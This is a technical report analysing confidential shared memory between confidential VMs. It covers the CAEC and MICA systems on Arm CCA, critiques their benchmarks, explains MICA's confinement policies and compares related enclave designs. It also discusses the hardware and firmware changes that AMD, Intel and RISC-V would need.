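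To measure speed, they used a Radxa Rock 5B, a small development board with 16 GB of memory. According to slides from FOSDEM (2026), a conference for open-source developers, the board costs about $250 and uses the Armv8.2 architecture, which is older than CCA. Software called OpenCCA makes up for the missing hardware by running the RMM and the realms in a separate part of the normal world. Bertschi and Shinde's *OpenCCA* (2025) explains why researchers needed a common board. Earlier projects had used many different ones, some ten years old or costing $10,000, which made their results hard to compare. Four of the 19 papers that Bertschi and Shinde looked at had no hardware measurements.

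The board has no Granule Protection Table, so nothing on it protects the realms. Measurements on it include the time the software takes, but not the time the hardware checks would add.

In the main test, a program in one realm wrote messages to shared memory and a program in another realm read them. Both programs polled, checking the memory continuously instead of waiting for an interrupt. Abdollahi and colleagues compared confidential shared memory with host-visible memory, which they tested with and without encryption. The encrypted messages carried a session number and a sequence number. The team ran each test 1,000 times and took the median delivery time and number of processor cycles. To measure throughput, they sent 1,000 messages one after another.

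| Encryption library used for comparison | Delivery time with CAEC | Processor cycles with CAEC | Throughput with CAEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 24 to 212 times lower | 25 to 209 times lower | 26 to 204 times higher |
| MbedTLS | 4.4 to 203 times lower | 4.5 to 200 times lower | 4.8 to 194 times higher |

In every comparison, the gain grew with the size of the message.

CAEC was also exactly as fast as sending unencrypted messages through host-visible memory. Abdollahi and colleagues conclude that encryption accounts for the entire difference in the table, and that seems right for this board. The equal speed also means that CAEC adds no overhead per message, which makes sense because the RMM isn't involved once the region exists. But this result was almost inevitable, because both kinds of page on this board are ordinary memory with no protection hardware in between. On a real chip,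 realm pages pass through memory encryption, so a small difference could appear.

### Why CAEC's gains are so much larger than MICA's

MICA, a later system by some of the same people, reduced delivery time by a factor of only 2.5 to 14.5. Al Sadi and colleagues built it on CAEC's shared memory and report that their additions don't slow communication. They also used OpenCCA, on a similar board, the Radxa Rock 5B+. Shared memory should therefore be about equally fast in both comparisons, so most of the gap between the results must come from the encrypted communication or from how the teams measured delivery time.

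| | CAEC | MICA |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption library | OpenSSL and MbedTLS | OpenSSL |
| Cipher | Not named | AES-256-CTR with HMAC-SHA256, or AES-256-CBC with PBKDF2 and HMAC-SHA256 |
| Message size | Smallest MbedTLS gains at 64 KB | Shared region of 256 KB |
| Special AES instructions | Not stated | Not stated |
| Repetitions | 1,000 | 10 |
| Reduction in delivery time | 4.4 to 212 times | 2.5 to 14.5 times |

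The missing detail about AES instructions is probably the most important one. Most server processors, and many Arm chips with the Cortex-A76 cores found on CAEC's board, have instructions that carry out the steps of AES in hardware. Software that doesn't use them is many times slower. Some arithmetic suggests which case applies here. Assume that either board can pass unencrypted data from one realm to the other at 5 GB per second, which is a guess but a plausible one. The largest gains then correspond to these speeds for encrypted messages:

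- CAEC with OpenSSL: 5 GB per second ÷ 204 ≈ 25 MB per second
- MICA: 5 GB per second ÷ 14.5 ≈ 345 MB per second

One would expect about 25 MB per second from AES without hardware support, counting both encryption and decryption. MICA's 345 MB per second would be hard to reach without that support. CAEC's comparison therefore probably ran AES in software, perhaps because of how the team built the libraries or because programs in the realm couldn't use the processor's AES instructions. This would also explain why OpenSSL and MbedTLS performed nearly the same for large messages, although OpenSSL usually benefits a lot from those instructions.

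MICA's encrypted setup is also an imperfect baseline. HMAC-SHA256, which protects the messages against changes, is usually slower than the method built into AES-GCM. PBKDF2, which turns a password into a key, is deliberately slow to hinder guessing. Two machines with an attested connection don't need it because they already share a strong secret. If the test ran PBKDF2 for every message, the result reflects the time spent on PBKDF2 more than the time spent on encryption.

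CAEC's message sizes raise a further problem. On Abdollahi and colleagues' poster, the smallest MbedTLS gain, 4.4 times, belongs to messages of 64 KB. Let f be the fixed time to hand over a message, c the time to move one byte, and e the time to encrypt and decrypt it. For a message of n bytes, the gain is:

gain = (f + (c + e)n) ÷ (f + cn)

For very long messages, this approaches 1 + e/c, which must be at least 203, the largest gain in delivery time over MbedTLS. A gain of only 4.4 at 64 KB then requires f to be at least 58 times as long as moving 64 KB, or about 0.8 milliseconds at 5 GB per second. But f should be a few microseconds at most for two programs that poll the same memory. Either the poster gives the wrong size or something other than encryption affected the measurements. The ratios are therefore a poor basis for predicting the gain at untested sizes, such as a 4 KB prompt.

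The code for both systems is public, according to the project's website, c3infer's *Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference*. Another team with the same $250 board could answer most of these questions in an afternoon, starting by running OpenSSL's built-in speed test inside a realm.

### What a server would probably show

A server encrypts much faster than the board seems to have done. Sommer and colleagues measured AES-GCM at 4.22 GB per second inside a CVM on an AMD server. There is no equivalent figure for an Arm server with CCA, but Arm's server cores have AES instructions too, so the order of magnitude should be similar. Assume also that one core copies memory at 10 GB per second. A 1 MB message then takes:

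- through confidential shared memory: 100 microseconds to write it and 100 to copy it out, or 200 in total
- through host-visible memory: 237 microseconds to encrypt it, 100 to copy it out and 237 to decrypt it, or 574 in total

Confidential shared memory is 2.9 times faster in this example. If the receiver trusts the sender enough to use the message in place, no second copy is needed and the gain rises to 5.7 times. With memory twice as fast, the gains would be about 5 and 10 times. The gain on a real server would therefore probably be 3 to 10 times for long messages, which is within MICA's range and far below 209. A faster cipher, such as the AEGIS variant that Sommer and colleagues also tested, would reduce these gains.

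For short messages, the time saved matters more than the ratio. Encrypting and decrypting a 4 KB prompt takes about two microseconds on a server, so CAEC can save at most that much, which is too little to justify changing a data center's firmware.

A constant flow of data is a better reason to use CAEC. At 10 GB per second, AES-GCM would need more than two full cores at each end, which CAEC would free for other work.

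## Limiting what a partner can do with shared data

Even with CAEC and attestation, the model's machine can pass the agent's prompt to the hypervisor. This might happen because of a bug in a logging library or code written after launch, or because the model's company wants the data.

Stopping a program from passing on data that it has to read is the confinement problem, which Butler Lampson described in 1973. Al Sadi and colleagues address it in MICA, published in November 2026 at the SIGOPS Annual Technical Conference. MICA restricts the channels through which data can leave a realm but puts no limits on the code inside. It uses CAEC's shared memory and, like CAEC, needs a modified RMM but no new hardware.

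### What a policy contains

A realm starts normally, with the hypervisor's help and access to host-visible memory. When it is ready, it uploads a policy to the RMM. The policy takes effect immediately, and nobody can change it while the realm runs. The model's machine has to load the weights before the upload because it may have no way to fetch them afterward. Al Sadi and colleagues also recommend giving the realm all its memory pages in advance, because a request for a missing page is an exit to the host, which the policy may block.

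The first part of a policy lists the realm's peers, the other realms it expects to be connected to. For each peer, it can include a hash of the peer's initial attestation report, and it has two settings:

- "Gateway" determines whether the peer may use host-visible memory.
- "Strict" determines whether the policy has to list all of the peer's channels. A peer that is not strict may have others.

An owner who wants to confine a partner needs both settings. Suppose the agent's policy forbids the model's machine from being a gateway but doesn't make it strict. The model's machine can't open a host-visible page, but it can have a protected channel to a fourth realm unknown to the agent's owner, and that realm may be a gateway. Making the model's machine strict closes this route. The agent's owner then has to know every channel that the model's machine uses, which is easy for a model with two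 channels but hard for a service with hundreds of customers.

The second part lists memory channels. Each has a size, a type (protected or host-visible) and the access rights of each realm. An entry can use "any" instead of a named peer to admit realms that the policy doesn't name, up to a fixed number or without limit. A network gateway can use this to serve agents that its owner knows nothing about. Agents that join through the same entry share the same memory, so the gateway's owner should create a separate region for each agent and limit each region to one agent.

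The last part covers exits, which pass control from the realm to the host. A realm exits when it calls the host or causes an exception, such as a page fault. A program could hide data in the arguments of a call, so the policy can allow each kind of exit, block it, or have the RMM scrub the information that goes with it. The RMM blocks any exit the policy doesn't list, although it can scrub a timer event instead so that a realm can't occupy a processor core forever.

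### How the firmware compares policies

The hypervisor marks the pages for protected channels in advance, and the RMM maps them into the realms without any access rights. A new table, the Shared Granule Table, records which realms have each page. When a realm uploads its policy, the RMM does the following:

1. It removes the realm's access to all host-visible memory that the policy doesn't list.
2. It checks that the marked pages match the protected channels in the policy, and that no physical page appears twice. Otherwise a realm could have a page as read-only at one address and writable at another.
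3. It puts the policy's channels in a queue and takes them one at a time. It identifies the realm at the other end by its hash or, if the policy has no hash, by looking up who shares the pages and has already uploaded a policy.
4. It compares the two policies. The channel's size, type and access rights must be compatible, and each realm must have the properties that the other requires. It then adds the other realm's channels to the queue, unless it has already checked them.
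5. When the queue is empty, it turns on the access rights. If it finds a conflict at any point, it terminates the realm that uploaded the policy.

Existing members of the group keep running after a conflict, so a hostile realm can't shut down a working group by uploading a policy that can't be satisfied.

The RMM measures policies separately from the realms' images, so the agent's policy and the gateway's policy can each contain the other realm's hash without creating a circular dependency.

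### A policy for the agent, the model and the gateway

In the running example, the user trusts the company behind the agent and the gateway, but expects the model's company to leak prompts if it can. Only the gateway should be able to reach the host. The agent's policy could list these peers:

| Realm | Hash | Gateway | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent (the realm itself) | Not needed | No | Yes |
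| Model | Left out | No | Yes |
| Gateway | Required | Yes | No |

It also lists four protected channels:

| Channel | Can write | Can only read |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Agent | Model |
| Answers | Model | Agent |
| Requests to the internet | Agent | Gateway |
| Replies from the internet | Gateway | Agent |

The policy lists no exits for the agent or the model, so the RMM blocks their exits. The gateway's own policy adds host-visible network buffers and the exits the gateway needs to use them.

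The gateway's hash matters most, because without it the hypervisor could connect a spying realm in the gateway's place. Leaving out the model's hash lets the model's company update its software without a change to the agent's policy, and the confinement doesn't depend on what that software does. However, the hypervisor could then connect a fake model, which couldn't send the prompt to anyone directly but could return answers designed to mislead the agent.

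Suppose the gateway uploads its policy first, and then the agent uploads its own. The RMM finds that the two policies agree and opens the two channels between them. The channels for prompts and answers stay inactive because the model's machine has no policy yet. The model's company then uploads a policy with the right two channels and a small host-visible buffer for debugging logs. In step 4, the RMM reaches the agent's policy, which requires the model's machine to be strict and not a gateway. The buffer violates both requirements, so the RMM terminates the model's machine before it reads any prompts. Without the buffer, the machine would have joined the group.

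The policy then has these effects:

| Attempted leak | Does the policy stop it? |
|---|---|
| The model copies a prompt to a host-visible page | Yes, it has no such page |
| The model sends a prompt to a fourth realm | Yes, the agent's policy lists no such channel |
| The agent opens its own internet connection | Yes, only the gateway can reach the network |
| The model hides data in the arguments of a call to the host | Yes, the RMM blocks the call |
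| The agent puts part of a prompt in a request to an approved website | No |
| The model hides instructions in an answer, and the agent follows them | No, if the resulting request is one that the gateway allows |
| The model varies how long it computes | No |

The gateway can check where a request is going, but a request to an approved website may still carry a secret. If the agent can send free text, such as a search query, it can leak a whole sentence at once. Fixed addresses only slow this down. An agent that can choose among 1,024 pages on an approved site conveys 10 bits with each choice, so it needs just 13 requests to reveal a 16-character password to the site's operator:

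16 characters × 8 bits ÷ 10 bits per request = 12.8 requests

The gateway needs its own rules for what requests may contain, and it can't apply them if the agent encrypts a request before handing it over.

Tracking the data rather than the channels would help with some of these cases, but MICA does not do this. *KingsGuard* (2026) proposes hardware that marks sensitive values inside an enclave and everything computed from them, and checks every write to memory outside. Somebody would still have to decide which marked data may leave, because almost every request an agent makes depends in some way on the user's prompt.

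Al Sadi and colleagues also exclude timing and cache effects from their threat model. The model could signal a one by computing for longer and a zero by finishing early, and the hypervisor could measure the difference. The RMM can add noise to the exits it scrubs, but this only partly solves the problem.

### One report for the whole group

Before sending a prompt, the user needs to know that all three policies are in force. An ordinary attestation report covers a single realm, so MICA adds a group report. The RMM starts at the realm that requests the report, follows the active channels, and records each member's attestation and policy and which channels are active. It signs a hash of the result. The report includes a random number from the user, as ordinary reports do.

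Any member can request the report, but only a gateway can send it to the user. A dishonest gateway could withhold the report but couldn't forge it.

The report describes the group at one moment, but new realms may join later through an "any" entry. The user should therefore check what the policies permit as well as who has joined. The policies are in plain text, so if agents from two customers use the same gateway, each customer's report will reveal the other's measurements and channels.

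If a member restarts, the report is no longer valid, and the companies have to form and attest a new group. Because the machines are separate, each company can still build its updates independently, but installing an update interrupts the other companies' work.

### Setup costs

Al Sadi and colleagues measured these costs on the board they used for their speed tests, with 512 MB of memory in each realm.

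| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Starting a realm | 2–4% longer |
| Uploading and checking a policy | About 1.5 seconds |
| Group report for two realms | 246 milliseconds |
| Group report for three realms | 598 milliseconds |
| Setting up a protected channel | About 0.06 seconds per page |
| Added firmware | 3,723 lines, or 7% of the RMM |

None of this overhead recurs with each message, but the group report may become slow for larger groups. Going from two realms to three more than doubled the time the report took, because the prototype's search of the Shared Granule Table takes time proportional to the square of the number of entries. A better index should fix this.

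The cost per page is a more serious obstacle to sharing weights. The 64 pages of the test channel take about 4 seconds, which is acceptable. At the same rate, a 16 GB model would take almost three days:

3.9 million pages × 0.06 seconds ≈ 234,000 seconds ≈ 65 hours

By default, the prototype also reserves only one page for the Shared Granule Table, which is too small for millions of entries. Mapping 2 MB at a time would cut setup time to about 8 minutes if each mapping took as long as it does now. Until someone adds 2 MB mappings, MICA is better suited to sharing prompts and answers than model weights.

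MICA adds about twice as many lines to the firmware as CAEC, though the percentage growth is similar (7% and 6%), apparently because the two teams started from versions of the RMM that differ in size. With MICA's additions, the user no longer has to trust every realm that handles the data. Al Sadi and colleagues calculate that this reduces the trusted application code by a factor of two to three.

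### What the tests and the Alloy model cover

To test whether policies could express realistic arrangements, the team ran four groups of realms in QEMU. The first was an agent with a gateway, and the second added a local language model. The third put a safety filter between the agent and the model, so that no prompt or answer could bypass it. The fourth was a video service in which each stage could write only to the next. If the service's encoder was compromised, it could read the video but could not send it to the host. These tests show that the policies are expressive enough to be useful. The security argument is based on reasoning about the rules, not on attempts to break the firmware.

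Al Sadi and colleagues also described the policy language in Alloy, a tool for modeling sets of objects and their relations and checking statements about them. A translator converts realms' policies into Alloy's format, so an owner can check before starting any machines whether two policies are compatible or whether a path exists from the model to the host. This is a good way to catch policy mistakes, because a single wrong setting can open an indirect route that is hard to spot by eye.

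The Alloy model covers the meaning of the policies but not the firmware that enforces them. Bugs in the firmware's 3,723 new lines of code could still cause it to misread a policy, skip a channel or mishandle two simultaneous uploads. Alloy also checks cases only up to a chosen size, which is enough for a fixed group of three machines but doesn't prove that the rules work for groups of any size. And since the model contains no messages, it can show that the agent has a path to the internet through the gateway but not what the agent will send along it.

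### Confinement inside each machine

Earlier systems put the restrictions inside the protected environment, around the program itself. *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) runs each company's program in a sandbox within an SGX enclave. The user defines or approves the graph of programs that the data will pass through. Once a program has received the data, it can't make system calls and can send its output only to the next program in the graph. The sandbox pads or cuts each output to a size that depends only on the input's size, so the output's length reveals nothing more about the input. The sandbox also resets the program's memory after each request.

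Ryoan limits slow leaks more strictly than MICA. A program in Ryoan receives each input only once, so it has only one chance to leak that input through its running time. Ryoan's sandbox could also round the running time up to one of eight fixed values, which would limit the leak to three bits per request. In MICA, the model can keep a prompt in memory and leak it bit by bit over many hours. Ryoan can also connect programs on different computers, while MICA's realms must share a host.

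These rules make Ryoan a poor fit for an agent, however. The graph can't contain loops, but an agent and a model send messages back and forth. Ryoan also forbids programs from generating code while they run. It slowed the four test applications by 27% to 419%, although Hunt and colleagues estimated part of the slowdown because the SGX features they needed were not yet available.

Ahmad and colleagues designed Veil, the monitor for AMD machines, to protect a trusted program from a compromised operating system in the same CVM. It does not stop that program from leaking its own data, because the program can still make system calls by copying their arguments to unprotected memory. Veil would help the agent's company protect the gateway, but it would not protect the user from the model's company.

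*Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) confines the service's program with a small monitor inside the kernel of an Intel trust domain, without changing the hypervisor. The monitor receives the client's data over an encrypted connection and puts them in a sandbox with the program. If the program then makes a system call or tries to exit to the host, the monitor kills it. The monitor also pads the results to a fixed length and returns them only to the client. Programs ran 4.5% to 13.2% slower, and a language model slowed the most. Eight sandboxes that shared one 4 GB model used about 8 GB of memory, compared with about 36 GB for separate copies.

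Erebor avoids the leak through an approved website because it sends results only to the client, but an agent in the sandbox could not use the internet at all. Zhang and colleagues also assume that one provider runs the whole service in one CVM, and they exclude timing channels, as MICA does. Their prototype simulates the connection to the client and omits one planned hardware check because Linux did not yet support it.

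Al Sadi and colleagues criticize Ryoan for requiring everyone to trust the sandbox. That is true, but MICA requires everyone to trust the modified RMM. The more important difference is what else the parties have to agree on:

| System | What the parties have to accept | What a confined program gives up |
|---|---|---|
| MICA | The modified RMM, compatible policies and the gateway's software | Direct access to the host |
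| Ryoan | SGX, the sandbox, the graph of programs and the size of each output | System calls, loops, memory of earlier requests and new code |
| Veil | The monitor, plus changes to the cloud provider's hypervisor | Little, since Veil trusts the program |
| Erebor | The monitor, the startup firmware and one CVM for the whole service | System calls and internet access once the data arrive |

Erebor's approach is better for a user who only wants a model to answer a private question, and it works on Intel servers already on sale. An agent that has to use both another company's model and the internet needs something closer to MICA, and a gateway with rules strict enough to justify trusting it.

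## The hardware and firmware changes that AMD, Intel and other designs would need

CAEC and MICA needed only new firmware, because the first version of Arm's CCA separates realms in firmware and gives them no keys of their own. AMD's ownership check is in hardware, and both AMD and Intel use separate keys. To let A and B share page X on any of these architectures, a design has to meet five requirements:

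- The platform must be able to record more than one machine as an owner of the page.
- All the owners must reach the page through the same encryption key.
- Each owner must agree to the sharing in a way that the hypervisor can't fake.
- Each owner needs its own permissions, because B should be able to read the weights but not change them.
- When an owner loses access, the platform must clear that owner's old address translations from every processor core.

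Even setting up a region takes more work with separate keys than in CAEC's prototype. A has already loaded the weights under its own key, so something has to read them with that key and write them back with the shared one. At 10 GB per second, a processor core would take about 1.6 seconds to copy a 16 GB model.

### Why a looser ownership check fails on AMD

Abdollahi and colleagues conclude that AMD's design can't support confidential shared memory without new hardware, because the processor accepts only the one ASID listed in a page's Reverse Map Table (RMP) entry. If a future chip skipped that check, VM B would still decrypt page X with its own key and read garbled data. If B wrote to the page, the processor would encrypt the data with B's key, and VM A would then read garbled data from its own page.

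The shared pages need a different key from A's and B's other memory. If A and B used one key for all their memory, as AMD's original SEV allowed, B could read pages that A never agreed to share. The hypervisor could take any of A's pages, assign it to B with the RMPUPDATE instruction, and wait for B to accept it. RMPUPDATE changes the page's owner without erasing its contents, so B could decrypt them with the common key. A would notice the next time it used the page, but B might have copied the data by then.

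### A second owner or a separate ASID for each region

AMD could extend its table in at least two ways. Both designs below are reasoning from AMD's published architecture, not AMD's plans.

The more obvious change is to add a second owner to each RMP entry, with its own ASID, guest address, Validated flag and permissions. If this doubles the entry from 16 to 32 bytes, a host with 512 GB of memory needs a table twice as large:

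512 GB ÷ 4 KB per page ≈ 134 million pages

134 million pages × 16 bytes ≈ 2 GB

134 million pages × 32 bytes ≈ 4 GB

The extra 2 GB is only 0.4% of the host's memory, but the host loses it even if none of its customers share anything. A more compact format might use less memory.

A bigger drawback is that the design allows only two owners, so a third inference service couldn't use the same copy of the weights. Adding fields for more owners would quickly take up too much memory. An entry with room for 512 guests, at 8 bytes per guest for an address and permissions, would take up 4,096 bytes, as much as the page it describes. The entry would also have to identify a key that all the owners can use.

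The alternative is to give each shared region its own ASID and key. The RMP entry then stays the same size, and a separate list records the region's members. It could work like this:

1. A and B each tell the secure processor that they agree to share, and identify each other by an attested identifier.
2. The secure processor picks an unused ASID, R, and generates a key for it. It records each member's ASID, the guest address where the region starts for that member, and the member's permissions. The hypervisor can't change this list.
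3. The hypervisor supplies the pages. Their RMP entries contain R as the owner and the page's position in the region in place of a guest address. A then copies the weights into the region.
4. When B reads a page, the processor finds R in the RMP entry and B in R's list of members. It checks that B used the right address and has permission to read.
5. The processor sends the request to the memory controller with R instead of B's own ASID, so the controller uses the region's key.

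The lookup in step 4 takes extra time, but the processor could cache the result with the address translation, as it already does for ordinary RMP checks. The list would take little memory, since a hundred regions with ten members each, at 32 bytes per member, would need 32 KB.

Because the hypervisor assigns ASIDs, it could shut down B and start a spying VM with B's old ASID. The secure processor would have to remove B from every list before letting another guest use that ASID. It already deactivates guests, so it could do this.

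| | Second owner in each entry | ASID and key for each region |
|---|---|---|
| Table for 512 GB of memory | 4 GB | 2 GB, plus a small list of members |
| Machines that can share a page | Two | As many as the list has room for |
| Common key | Needs an additional mechanism | Included |
| Removing B from a 16 GB region | Change up to 3.9 million entries, then clear B's translations | Change one list, then clear B's translations |

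A separate ASID for each region is the better design, mainly because it handles ownership and keys together. But it requires the processor to switch ASIDs between pages while the same guest is running, a substantial hardware change. Neither design would help existing AMD servers.

### What Intel could change in firmware

Intel's ownership check is in the TDX Module, so Intel could relax it with a firmware update. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that the module could allow a second mapping when both trust domains have agreed to it. They know of no hardware limitation that would prevent this, although they say a full design would need a separate paper.

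The PAMT, the table that records page ownership, wouldn't necessarily have to grow. Its owner field contains the address of a trust domain's main control page. For a shared page, the field could instead point to a control page for the region, with a list of members and their permissions. This goes beyond what Abdollahi and colleagues describe, but it follows the same logic as the region list for AMD. When the hypervisor takes back a shared page, the module would have to remove it from every member and make sure none of them can still use an old translation, as it already does for a single owner.

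CAEC's measurements give a rough idea of how much a more complicated check would slow down machines that share nothing. With the modified firmware, mapping a page took 0.4% more processor cycles and removing one took 0.7% more. The measured time rose by about 14%, or 1.3 microseconds per operation, and Abdollahi and colleagues don't explain why it rose so much more than the cycle counts. Even if the larger figure is right, the roughly 49,000 operations they recorded while a realm started would take only about 0.06 seconds longer.

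The encryption key is a harder problem on Intel. Abdollahi and colleagues propose a separate key for each region, which the module would select by writing the region's key identifier (HKID) into the page-table entries. They say TDX already puts an HKID in every entry, but the processor uses one HKID for all of a trust domain's private memory. As things stand, B would use its own key for page X, so the proposal seems to need a change to the processor as well as the firmware.

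A firmware-only version would have to run A and B under the same HKID. This is less dangerous than a common key on AMD because the TDX Module initializes a page before giving it to another trust domain, so the hypervisor couldn't expose A's data just by moving a page to B. But if a bug in the module mapped one of A's private pages into B, B would read the data unencrypted. The companies would also have to agree on the common key before starting their machines, so a running machine couldn't add a new partner.

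### How many keys sharing would use

The processor carries the HKID in the upper bits of the physical address. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible identifiers but leaves one bit fewer for addressing memory. The memory controllers also need space to store a key for every identifier. The host's startup settings divide the identifiers between ordinary encrypted memory and trust domains, so the number available to trust domains depends on the server's configuration as well as its processor. AMD's ASIDs have a similar limit, which Asad and colleagues put at a few hundred.

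Sharing can use up these identifiers quickly. The agent, the model and the gateway need three for their own memory. MICA's example policy gives them four protected channels, so a separate key for each channel brings the total to seven. On a host with 500 identifiers:

500 ÷ 3 ≈ 166 groups without shared memory

500 ÷ 7 ≈ 71 groups with a key for each channel

Using one key for each set of members would be better. The prompts and answers pass between the same two machines, so they could share one key, and the gateway's two channels could share another. Each group would then need five identifiers, and the host could run 100 groups. Sharing keys gives up very little protection, because the same two machines could use both keys if they were separate. The page permissions would still prevent the model from changing the prompts.

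The two inference services need only one additional identifier for the weights, and get 16 GB of memory back.

### Encryption contexts on Arm

Arm's Memory Encryption Contexts come closer to meeting the key requirement, because the hardware already allows a separate context for each shared region, as Abdollahi and colleagues propose for CAEC. The RMM would have to record the region's context along with its members, and use that context whenever it maps one of the region's pages. It would also need to clear old copies of a page from the processor's caches before changing the page's context. Otherwise data cached under A's context might later overwrite data that a member had written under the new one.

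The number of contexts a realm can use at once matters as much as the total number the chip has. If a chip allowed only one besides the realm's own, the agent would have to use the same context to communicate with both the model and the gateway. The RMM would still control which pages each machine could reach, but a mistake in its page tables could let the model read the agent's requests to the gateway. Anyone adapting CAEC for another chip should check this limit first.

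### What earlier enclave designs achieved

Researchers worked on shared memory for enclaves before CVMs became common. They didn't have to solve the encryption-key problem, because SGX encrypts all enclave memory with a common key, and the two RISC-V designs below left memory encryption out of their prototypes. Their work is more useful for the other requirements.

Plug-In Enclaves add read-only sharing to Intel's SGX. *Confidential Serverless Made Efficient with Plug-In Enclaves* (Li, Xia and Chen, 2021) proposes them because short cloud functions took 5.6 to 422.6 times longer inside SGX, mostly due to the time needed to create an enclave. A "plug-in" enclave holds content that many functions need, such as Python, a software library or a machine learning model. A "host" enclave holds one customer's secrets and maps the plug-ins it needs.

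The design adds a page type for shared memory and two instructions, EMAP and EUNMAP, which attach and detach an entire plug-in. A function that writes to a shared page gets its own copy, so the original never changes. The platform needs to measure the plug-in only once, rather than once for each function.

This cut startup time by 94.74% to 99.57%. It also made data transfer between functions 16.6 to 20.7 times faster, because the data could stay in one host enclave while the system swapped the plug-ins around it. No processor has the two new instructions, so Li and colleagues ran the tests on a real SGX machine and added a delay wherever a program would use one of them. The results therefore depend on the delays they assumed. SGX was also an easy baseline to beat, because its own instructions took about 88,000 cycles to measure a 4 KB page, compared with 9,000 for ordinary software.

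Elasticlave lets enclaves write to shared memory as well as read it. The owner of a region sets the maximum permissions for each partner, and a partner can lower or raise its own permissions within that limit. Each region also has a lock. While one enclave holds it, no other enclave, including the owner, can access the region. The holder can pass the lock directly to a chosen partner, so no third enclave can take it first.

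A lock lets the receiver check and use a message in place, whereas a receiver in CAEC has to copy it first. On a CVM, taking the lock would mean changing the other machines' page tables and clearing their cached translations. Mapping a single page took about 10 microseconds on CAEC's development board, while copying a 4 KB prompt takes about 0.4 microseconds at 10 GB per second, so a lock would make sense only for large messages.

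Yu and colleagues tested Elasticlave on a simulated four-core RISC-V processor. It was more than 60 times faster than encrypted messages for 512-byte records and about 600 times faster for 64 KB records. The encrypted version included the extra enclave that keeps reads and writes in order, so the gain over a direct buffer would be smaller.

The TEEMATE paper lists Elasticlave as needing modified hardware, but Elasticlave's prototype used existing processor features. The prototype's limit of 16 protection registers could be raised, but every eight additional registers increased the area of the processor by about 1%. If that rate held, supporting 500 regions would make this processor more than 60% larger. The percentage increase would be smaller on a big server processor, but page tables in ordinary memory are clearly a better way to support hundreds of regions.

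### What Cerberus proved

A design can have all the right fields and instructions and still contain a mistake in its rules. Lee, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Cerberus*, addressed this by choosing a form of sharing simple enough to verify mathematically. They compared four models by the number of access relations a platform has to track, with m memory regions, n enclaves and at most k shared regions per enclave:

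| Model | What an enclave can use | Growth in access relations |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | Its own memory | m |
| Single sharing | Its own memory and one shared region | m |
| Capped sharing | Its own memory and up to k shared regions | kn + m |
| Arbitrary sharing | Any region that others share with it | mn |

With 1,000 regions and 500 enclaves, the total is on the order of 1,000 for single sharing and 500,000 for arbitrary sharing. CAEC allows arbitrary sharing, but its tables only need entries for sharing that takes place.

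Cerberus uses single sharing and makes the shared memory read-only. An enclave calls Snapshot to freeze itself permanently. The operating system can then call Clone to create new enclaves that start from the frozen contents. If a clone writes to a page, it gets its own copy, which the others can't read. Secrets have to arrive after cloning, because every clone can read whatever was in the original.

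The proof covers three properties: an enclave's measurement correctly identifies its initial state, outsiders can't affect its execution except through its inputs, and they can't learn its secrets except through its outputs. Without sharing, the proof can rely on the rule that an enclave owns every page it can reach. Cerberus changes this to "the enclave or its snapshot owns the page". With arbitrary sharing, the rule would have to cover any number of possible owners, which would make automatic checking much harder. The extension took about three months of work, and the computer checks ran in less than an hour.

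Lee and colleagues also built Cerberus on Keystone, an open-source system for enclaves on RISC-V. Creating a copy of a running program took 23 milliseconds regardless of its size, while an SGX system needed more than six seconds for a program with 400 MB of data. Copying each page when it was first written to slowed programs by 3.9% on average and 19% at worst.

The proof covers the model, not Keystone's code. The model assumes a single processor core and operations that never overlap, so the proof can't show that a platform clears old translations from every core when it revokes access, which is relatively easy to get wrong on a real server. CAEC would need a broader proof because it also allows writing and several regions per machine.

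Even so, freezing would be a useful addition to CAEC, where company A can still change the weights after company B has checked them. If A could ask the RMM to make the region read-only for everyone, and the RMM kept it that way until B detached, B could hash the weights once and rely on the result. Freezing wouldn't work for prompts and answers, but it suits weights and would be easier to verify than writable sharing.

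### RISC-V and announced support

RISC-V is an open processor architecture, and its design for CVMs, the Confidential VM Extension (CoVE), resembles Arm's. *CoVE* (2023) describes a Memory Tracking Table that separates confidential memory from the host's memory. A trusted program, the TEE Security Manager, manages the guests and, according to Ortiz's *RISC-V Confidential Computing*, all of their second-stage page tables.

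The isolation between two CoVE guests therefore depends on trusted software, so a CAEC-like change should be possible there too. If a chip also encrypts each guest's memory with a separate key, the guests would need a common key for the shared pages. RISC-V International's *Implementing Application Processor TEEs using RISC-V Supervisor Domains* (2025) explains that the architecture can also support more than two hardware-separated domains. Sharing memory would be easier between two guests in the same domain, because sharing across domains would also require changes to the tracking table's rules.

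CoVE's functions for "memory sharing/un-sharing" appear to move a guest's pages between confidential and non-confidential memory, the only two kinds in the 2023 design. They would let a guest share memory with the host, but not privately with another guest.

CoVE is also not yet ready for general use. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2024) list version 0.7 of the specification as a release candidate. At the end of 2025, *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* still described the specifications as not completely ready and reported that no hardware existed for some of the extensions CoVE needs.

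There is no clear sign that any processor vendor plans to offer confidential shared memory. Abdollahi and colleagues did not find it in any existing CVM architecture. A vendor could still have an unpublished design or a relevant patent, so a large customer should ask AMD, Intel or Arm directly. For now, customers should not buy servers expecting an update to add the feature.

### Machines on different hosts

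All of these designs require A and B to run on the same computer. On different computers, they have no physical page in common, and neither processor has the other's keys. Asad and colleagues note that AMD's memory keys never leave the secure processor unencrypted. A and B must then send each other encrypted messages over the network, and each needs its own copy of the weights.

Compute Express Link (CXL), a standard for connecting processors to memory and other devices, could provide the common page. It lets several servers use one pool of memory, and newer versions let them use the same region at the same time. CXL's TEE Security Protocol, designed for confidential computing, helps a host authenticate a memory device and protect a CVM's data there. Sharing that data privately with a CVM on another host is harder than protecting it for one host, and would require several additions.

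The pool would need CVM identifiers that are valid across hosts. ASID 7 on one server is unrelated to ASID 7 on another, so a list of members would have to identify both the host and the CVM. Each company would also have to attest the other's host and the memory device. The software that assigns parts of the pool to servers should have no more power over the data than a hypervisor has now.

The hosts would also need a common way to encrypt the region. The memory device could hold the key and use a separately encrypted link to each processor, but both companies would then have to trust the device with unencrypted data. The two processors could instead attest each other and exchange a region key. A shared key would not be enough, because AMD's encryption also depends on the physical address, and the same page may have a different address on each host. The processors could use the page's position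 in the region instead of its physical address.

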